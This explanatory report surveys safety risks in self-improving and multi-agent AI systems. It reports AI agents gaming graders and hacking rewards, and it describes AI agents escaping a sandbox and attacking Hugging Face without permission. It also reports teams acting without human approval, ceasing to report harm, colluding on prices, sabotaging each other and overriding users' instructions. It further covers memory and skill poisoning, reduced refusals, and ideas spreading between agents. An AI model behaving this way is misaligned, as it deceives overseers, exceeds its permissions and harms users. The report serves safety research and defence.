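In all of these runs, the work could be divided. The compiler shows how much this depends on the way people set up the task, since the agents and the goal stayed the same while the test changed. Some work always has to happen in order, and this limits the speed that more agents can bring. If 5% of a project must be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among 1,000 agents, the project goes

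1/(0.05 + 0.95/1000) ≈ 19.6

times as fast as with one agent. Ten thousand agents would raise this only to about 20.

The Fermat and compiler teams also kept a record of progress outside any single agent's memory, such as a graph, a database or a shared repository, so agents could find out what remained to be done without asking all the others. This avoids much of the growth in messages that Kim and colleagues measured in small teams. But a shared repository is not enough by itself. The agents that built the fantasy game had one, along with a forum, and the older models still failed to combine their work.

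Finally, a machine could check the results. Lean rejects faulty proofs, and a compiler can be tested by whether it builds a working kernel. The team can then use any member's work without having to trust it, and poor attempts do no harm beyond their cost. The 80 agents building the game had no such test. Software could detect a conflict between two pull requests, but not that the game was no fun to play.

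## How faulty scores mislead self-improving agents, and what safeguards exist

Lean made the largest team projects possible because it rejects faulty proofs. Most evaluators are less reliable, and a search that tests hundreds of candidates gives each weakness in the evaluator hundreds of chances to affect the result.

### Why selection magnifies errors

A candidate's score has two parts:

measured score = true quality + error.

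A candidate's measured score is its true quality plus a random error, so selecting the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors as well as good ones. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points across candidates and the error has one of 4. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. If quality and error are both normally distributed, true quality makes up, on average, 9/25 (36%) of the winner's lead over the average candidate, and luck makes up the other 64%.

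Now suppose the evaluator also has a fault that adds 30 points to any candidate that exploits it, and that one candidate in 100 does so. On average, the results are:

| Candidates tested | Winner's measured lead, sound evaluator | True part of that lead | Chance that a candidate exploits the fault | Winner's true lead, faulty evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 63% | 2.0 |
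| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | almost 100% | 2.7 |

When luck is the only source of error in the scores, a larger search exaggerates the gain but still finds better agents. When the evaluator also has a fault that candidates can exploit, testing 100 candidates produces a worse agent on average than testing ten, because a candidate that exploits the fault nearly always wins, regardless of its quality. With 1,000 candidates, about ten exploit the fault and the search can pick the best of them, but it gets less than half the gain that a sound evaluator would have given.

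Retesting the winning agent corrects a score inflated by luck, but not one inflated by an exploit in the agent's code, because the exploit works just as well the second time. The agent's descendants also inherit the exploit.

This kind of luck is one cause of overfitting, in which an agent does better on the tasks that guided the search than on others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided its search but only about 14 on the other 175. The second figure assumes that its results on the 50 stayed the same.

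### Points without the work

Reward hacking can leave an agent with a high score and no improvement. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce hallucinations, and one agent raised its score without solving the problem.

Such faults are common in training tasks too. While training Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues checked the logs every one to three days and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. (An environment is a kind of task together with its software and grader.) The main classes of fault overlap, so one environment can appear in several rows:

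| Fault | Environments repaired |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer | 60 |
| Broken tasks or wrong grading | 34 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Existing software could do work meant for the agent | 15 |
| The solution was available somewhere the agent could reach | 14 |
| The reward favoured activity or did not distinguish good play from bad | 11 |
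| Stored answers to the public test cases could pass | 2 |

Grading errors, like reward hacking, mislead training. If a grader gives zero to a correct answer, the model learns to avoid whatever produced that answer. Zarov and colleagues point out that these false zeros correlate with particular kinds of behaviour, so they push training in one direction and do not average out like ordinary noise.

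Faults were often visible in the scores themselves. In one environment, 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly the same score, the one given for a particular constant answer. That score was 75% of the best genuine result. The team also rebuilt the work behind the three best attempts in each environment to see what it did.

Repairs did not always last. After the team removed the solutions from one environment's files, agents found them elsewhere in 24 of 66 attempts in one check. Those attempts averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Some protections also blocked legitimate work. Zarov and colleagues concluded that it is better to enforce the property a task is supposed to test, for example by generating new test cases for every submission, than to block each trick separately.

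Faulty scores are also a concern because, in earlier research, models that learned to hack rewards in coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

### What agents lose when nobody tests for it

A change can be a real improvement and still damage something the score doesn't measure, such as an agent's habit of refusing harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they looked for it after changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows.

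To study self-improvement that changes a model's weights, Shao and colleagues tested the published Absolute Zero models, which had trained on their own programming exercises. Every model was less safe than the one it started from. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

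For memory, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies during three rounds of ordinary software repair. For workflows, AFlow spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to solve ordinary programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both systems to write harmful code:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
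| Memory | Harmful attempts that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful attempts that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent was given a reminder that its memories were only for reference and that it had to decide independently. The workflow was given one to consider safety when combining answers. Each reminder restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The evolved workflow just wrote three solutions and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step favored detailed solutions, and the most detailed response to a harmful request can also be the most harmful.

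Memory can also teach an agent bad shortcuts. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to connect refunds with good ratings. In a larger test with 40 cases and seven models, Shao and colleagues wrote misleading memories and gave them to the agents. The agents then acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, or 51.4% with a reminder, but never did so without the memories. The test measures the effect of misleading memories, not how often agents acquire them.

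The tool results are harder to interpret as a decline because there is no "before" figure. Across 25 pairs of tasks, agents based on eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average when they reused a tool they had made earlier. Some of the tools were insecure, and in other cases the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary check. Agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in public software. The best model refused to turn such software into a tool 7.3% of the time, and explicitly telling it to check for safety raised this to 69.0%.

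### Is the experience itself to blame?

Lessons that an agent stores from harmless tasks can make it less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with ReasoningBank, which stores short lessons from past tasks. With lessons from only harmless tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour on a set of harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. Because longer instructions could themselves weaken an agent's safety training, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The rate was then 38%, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase.

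With another memory system, all seven models also became less safe on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues explain that lessons from successful tasks describe how to get things done and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of these lessons at once made the problem worse.

Some of the increase has a less worrying cause. In 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases in a simulated household, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. These agents had previously failed at the harmful task through lack of skill rather than caution.

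Agents that also stored lessons from requests they had refused stayed safer, but they began to refuse harmless requests.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.6 Luna, as personal assistants. It compared each agent that could update its instructions, memory or tools with a copy that could not. The updates raised the share of completed test tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the updated agents failed the safety check in 43.9% of 720 tests, while the copies never failed it.

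That contrast exaggerates the danger, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the updated agent failed and its copy did not. A fairer comparison covers every task the search tried, on which the updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies in 833 (24%). Even this gap may be too large, since the search kept revising tasks to make the updated agents more likely to fail.

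Faulty tools caused more failures than faulty instructions or memories. One agent, for instance, wrote a tool that removed private details only when the agent requested it, so a later task could expose them.

The risk is greater when some of the past requests were malicious. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings to an outside server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs that script again. Mao and colleagues alternated malicious and harmless tasks, then cleared everything except the saved skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. All the agents used the same base model,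 MiniMax-M2.7, so the 21 results are less independent than they look.

### Safeguards and their limits

Held-out tests are the usual remedy for overfitting. In the example above, testing the winner of 100 candidates on new tasks would reduce its average lead from 12.5 points to the true 4.5. But if the new tasks use the same faulty grader, an exploit that added 30 points will add 30 points again. Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. A team that tries ten agents on the held-out tasks and releases the best one has made those tasks part of the selection.

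Developers can also keep the evaluator and the selection rule where the agent cannot edit them, as Zhang and colleagues did. Zarov and colleagues kept reference answers outside the agents' workspace and added hidden tests only at grading time. However, a fixed part cannot improve, and Zhang and colleagues left making the search process editable to future work. An agent can also game a grader without editing it, for example by giving a constant answer that earns points even though the grader works as written.

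A search could protect abilities that the main score doesn't measure by keeping only agents that pass safety tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could test whether each new agent refuses harmful requests as reliably as earlier ones. The comparison should be with the first agent, because if each agent may refuse two percentage points fewer requests than its parent, the refusal rate can fall 20 points in ten generations without any agent failing the test. Small drops are also hard to detect. For an agent that refuses 90% of harmful requests, a test with 100 requests has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points.

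When a safety test decides which agents survive, agents can overfit or game it like any other score. An agent that refuses almost everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, so the test needs harmless ones as well.

Mao and colleagues tried something similar with individual skills in a system called SafeEvolve. When the agent saves a skill, a model checks it for risk and deletes or narrows the unsafe parts. The system also tracks harm in later tasks and retires skills repeatedly involved in it. This reduced harmful behaviour in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed steps that later tasks needed. A second version accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. This version reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept the completion rate within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's. However, the system depends on another model's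 judgement of risk, which can also be wrong.

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do while it is changing. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, with strict time limits. Agents can still escape from a sandbox. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. Full isolation also rules out useful work, such as tasks that require downloading software, so Zarov and colleagues filtered individual network requests for those tasks. Sandboxing also offers no protection once the finished agent is put to work outside the sandbox, where it keeps the habits it acquired.

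If something goes wrong, a recorded lineage, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, lets people find the change responsible and return to an earlier version. Ren and colleagues trace automatic rollback to the 1990s, when the success-story algorithm undid a system's changes to itself if they had not led to lasting increases in the rate of reward. That algorithm still relied on the reward, so it would have kept a change that successfully exploited a flaw in how reward was assigned. Rollback also can't reverse refunds already paid or retrieve private data already sent, and finding the right change to undo can be difficult. Das and colleagues could attribute failures to an agent's updates as a whole, but to isolate the effect of one update, they would have needed to compare the agent with an otherwise identical one that lacked it.

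In a test on Kimi K2.5, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures due to changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those due to tools, because an agent can reason sensibly and then call a faulty tool. Inspecting the tools and checking their output would help catch these failures. The monitor also needs access to the full reasoning, which some companies hide.

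### Company thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies have also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the threshold is crossed if Claude could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if AI progress is double what it would have been without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase.

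Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, not 18. Making researchers twice as productive does not necessarily double progress, so Anthropic's figures on how much code Claude writes are not enough to determine whether the company has crossed the threshold.

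Crossing it would not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans to test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish risk reports with outside review. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap whatever its competitors do, but Anthropic describes those goals as public targets, not hard commitments. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stricter measures, including making a strong argument that models have not acquired dangerous goals, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

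The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold is reached when a model is a superhuman research scientist, or when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace lasts several months. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

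The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's framework does not define a superhuman research scientist or specify which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. It adds that outside groups evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Relying on OpenAI's own evaluation has the same weakness as letting an agent grade its own work, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

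The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other if it can fully automate, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI.

A company can confirm that it has crossed one of the speed thresholds only after a lasting acceleration has happened, and by then the faster research may already have produced stronger models. Anthropic's rule partly avoids this problem by also counting a doubling that the company expects, but a forecast depends more on judgement.

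### A proposed ban in Congress

Some members of the US Congress want legal limits instead of voluntary ones. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support it but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

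The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and does not mention recursive self-improvement. One part of the definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which, read broadly, might include models already in use. Another part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would have to specify which improvements count. A rule against any AI that helps build better AI would cover AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, as well as ordinary coding assistants at AI companies. A rule limited to systems that rewrite themselves without human involvement would be easier to avoid, because a company could have an employee approve each change.

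## How groups of agents behave differently from their members

Safety tests usually examine one agent at a time. A team may fail a test that each of its members passes, because the members divide the work and influence each other, and because copies of one model often make the same mistake.

### Agents that wait alone but act together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, change it and shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can be incorrigible as a group.

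The analysis starts from an earlier model with one agent and one human. The agent can act immediately, wait for the human to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. It counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative. Waiting has value because the agent doesn't know whether its action would help or harm, and the human can stop a harmful one. But the human sometimes decides wrongly, so an agent that is confident enough would rather not wait.

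If the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ and β both at 1, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.48 waits, and one that expects 0.55 acts.

In the group version, several agents with one human overseer choose at the same time whether to act, switch off or wait, and they cannot communicate. They all receive the same payoff, so they have no reason to compete, but they may disagree about what each action is worth. The group is corrigible if two conditions hold. First, everyone waiting is an equilibrium, meaning no agent would do better by changing only its own choice. Second, in every other equilibrium, no agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

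In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, again with σ and β at 1. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so together they are worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table gives the payoffs that agent 1 and agent 2 expect, in that order:

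| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 waits for permission, because its expected payoff is 0.49 if it waits and 0.48 if it acts. Agent 2 also waits when agent 1 is off, so each would pass a test on its own. But when both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 then does better by acting too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and agent 1 keeps acting because returning to waiting would lower its payoff from −0.10 to −0.18. Both end up acting without permission, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited. This happens because an agent that waits leaves the human free to run only the other campaign, which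 the agent believes is harmful.

This cannot happen if the values of the two actions simply add up, because the other agent then contributes the same amount whatever the first one does, so its contribution doesn't affect the first agent's choice. But a small departure from adding up is enough to make it possible. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent is going to act, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it acts too.

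The result depends on the human being fallible, since waiting would never be worse than acting if the human always chose the best option. It also doesn't show how often real agents behave this way, because language models may not compare expected payoffs. Communication might help, since both advertising agents would prefer an agreement to wait. But agent 1 would still gain slightly by breaking the agreement, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that agents could misrepresent their intentions.

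### Teams that drop the safety goal

Experiments with language models have also found teams that behave worse than a single agent, for more ordinary reasons. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten involve writing consulting proposals, such as one to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two involve writing software. One program had to recommend news articles from a set in which false stories got more views, and the other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment was expensive.

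With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. The grader was a language model, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent's proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38.

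The logs contain evidence of two possible causes. First, agents with a narrow job, such as a financial projection, did not consider ethics unless their assignment mentioned it, while an agent working alone saw the whole problem. Second, when a consulting agent objected, its colleagues ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software team, one agent approved a plan that promoted misinformation even though the agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

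In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to prevent this. They repeated the two software tasks with five Claude models and teams of one manager and eight programmers. The sepsis program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which is impossible. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharge the other 73 at $500 each, for an average of $1,445. So the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

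With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed when each bystander leaves it to someone else to help. The programmers mostly kept to their own modules, and they were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program or fix a problem they found.

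Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different arrangements. The middle column below shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each one caught than the ordinary team, after allowing for differences between models. The right-hand column shows what remains of that gain after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain left unexplained |
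|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Testing, discovery and repair account for most of the single agent's advantage and most of what a safety lead adds. The specification seems instead to make each programmer more cautious. However, the model that labelled the logs had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, testing, discovery and repair explained much less of the gap.

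Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This qualifies the argument in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) that separate duties, limits on what each agent sees and adversarial review can make a group reliable even if its members are not. Limiting what agents see can keep one bad agent from doing much damage, but in the experiments of Shen and colleagues it also made agents lose sight of the ethical goal. The safety lead worked better because it was responsible for the whole program and could change any file.

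### Refusing to take part without telling anyone

An agent that refuses to do harm may still leave people unaware that something is wrong. Zarov and colleagues tested for this while they trained Avalon-M1's teams on a shared reward. At ten points in training, they ran three simulated scenarios 30 times each. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack.

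| Scenario | Refused the harmful act | Reported it at step 50 | Lowest later rate | Reported it at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | All agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Doctored report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | All agents | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

Refusals therefore stayed almost universal, while reporting fell and did not recover in two of the scenarios. In the doctored-report scenario, reporting was back at 68% by step 190, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 could be due to chance. The agents mostly still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs until step 180, but this fell to 70% by the end.

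Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the team, but they did not test this explanation. The study also had no single agent trained on the same tasks for comparison, so it is unclear whether the shared reward caused the decline or whether long training on any task score would have caused it too.

### The same choice, many times over

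Copies of one model can also cause trouble by behaving alike. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on groups of Claude agents. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a group whose agents could build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

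A duplicate name does little harm, but the same tendency can overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. They all tried to get ahead by submitting requests constantly, which would have been a minor nuisance from one agent but made the queue almost useless for everyone. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

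Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic put three to eight of them in a market where each had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A company that tested one of these agents alone would not have seen this behaviour.

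Shared mistakes also make agreement between agents less informative. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study in which three agents sorted cases by urgency and made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the errors, so checking only for disagreement would have missed more than half of them.

### Facts that stay private and instructions that clash

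A group can also fail because it doesn't use everything its members know. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent therefore sees more points for A, but together they know four for B and only three for A. For each model, Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 similar problems. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

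Agents that trust each other more would do better on such problems but would be easier to deceive. In another test, an agent had to make routing decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. As the source lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 was therefore better both at using a lone colleague's evidence and at resisting a false report.

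Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model incompatible instructions for one program, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Over four hours, some groups settled the conflict by force, while in others all but one agent gave up. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

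In some runs, the Mythos 5 agents made peace only after one agent had won by force and the agents had reversed that result. In many of the successful runs, the agents asked a human to intervene, but in several they organised a contest among themselves, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. These contests settled the conflict peacefully, but nobody had authorised the agents to decide whose instructions to follow.

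Milder conflicts are likely to be common when several people each have an agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated everyday tasks, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A team leader and clear priorities helped with the budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders.

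### Does bad behaviour spread?

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated without permission. The Cooperative AI Foundation sees this as a warning about groups in general. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, its research strategist, Anderson, argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a particular situation, other copies are likely to follow. This can happen without a hidden long-term goal, so evidence that today's models lack one would not rule out many agents suddenly failing at once. Anderson acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strong this effect is.

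A controlled experiment gives a more reassuring picture of one way it could happen. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas that lead agents who adopt them to spread them to others. They used an evolutionary search to write versions that spread well. They then planted one in a member of a six-agent programming team, or in the first of a chain of agents that met briefly in pairs and kept only their files afterwards.

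Some of the ideas spread through both, but harmful ones spread less easily than harmless ones. In the programming teams, agents based on Gemini 3 Flash adopted a belief that AI should dominate humans, while those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Agents with a task to do were also less susceptible than idle ones, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. In long chains the message often changed, and some versions kept spreading after losing most of their original content.

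The best protection was a short warning about self-spreading ideas in each agent's instructions, which stopped nearly all transmission. If a carrier converts a share *p* of the agents it meets, the number of carriers grows only if each one meets more than 1/*p* others. At 50%, three meetings produce 1.5 new carriers on average, so the number grows by half each round. If a warning cut the rate to 2%, each carrier would have to meet more than 50 agents. The warning still worked when the search looked for versions of the idea that could overcome it, and warned agents often persuaded the carrier to drop the idea.

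Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They also tried to spread ideas through posts on a simulated social network, but the same search found no version that worked. Anderson accepts that this kind of spread is easy to prevent at the moment, but suspects that the ideas that would arise in a real group are hard to simulate.

A more serious limit is that agents can fail together without influencing each other. Many agents in a company may work on the same code or visit the same website, and something there could mislead them all. The agents that chose the same branch name did not need to persuade each other either. A warning about ideas from other agents would not prevent such failures. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, preferably one from another family, because it is less likely to share their weaknesses.

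### Are newer models safer in groups?

Mythos 5's results on hidden facts, lying sources and conflicts suggest that some of these problems shrink as models improve. Shen and colleagues found similar progress when they replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the team's ethics deficit fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis. On the news task, however, the single agent and the team became more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 0.14.

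Srinivasan and colleagues found no steady trend in their later experiments. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams trailed their single agent by 59 points, the largest gap of the five models. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' teams trailed by 12 to 17. A good team result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

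Results also differ between developers. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but this does not show that those teams were safe. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-Mini had trouble following the team's instructions, such as the format for emails. Models also varied in their resistance to spreading ideas, and capability alone did not explain the variation.

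### Testing and training whole groups

Developers would have to test teams directly to find such problems, and few do. In August 2026, Anderson looked at the system cards that companies publish with their models and found only one multi-agent evaluation apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5: Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Zarov and colleagues note that Anthropic has since tested teams of up to 100 copies of Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, but the result they cite is about performance.

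Outside the system cards, developers can now use several public tests. Shen and colleagues released their 12 scenarios, and Srinivasan and colleagues released the software they used to run teams with different roles and lines of communication. Paliskara and colleagues turned three of their environments into a benchmark called MAMUBench. These tests cover only a few kinds of work, and most of the results so far come from Claude models.

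Training could also help, but each way of rewarding a group has its own risks. Rewarding agents for cooperation, as in Avalon-M1's training, can teach them to defer to the group. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents contributed to such deference. Crediting each agent separately could instead lead agents to exaggerate their contributions or hide their work so that others can't claim it. The way of assigning credit that most improves performance may therefore not be the safest.

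Competition can teach agents to exploit others. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. It is encouraging that a developer can find the cause of bad group behaviour and remove it. But agents still need some way to deal with hostile agents, which part of that training was meant to provide.

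Zarov and colleagues plan to reward agents for reporting problems to people outside the team. The reward would have to depend on whether a report is true and useful, or agents could earn it by raising false alarms. Similarly, adding a model that penalises bad behaviour may teach agents to hide that behaviour if it still earns a high reward. Agrawal and colleagues suggest changing the incentives themselves, for example with rewards that account for how each agent's action affects the value of the others' actions, or that favour waiting for approval together.
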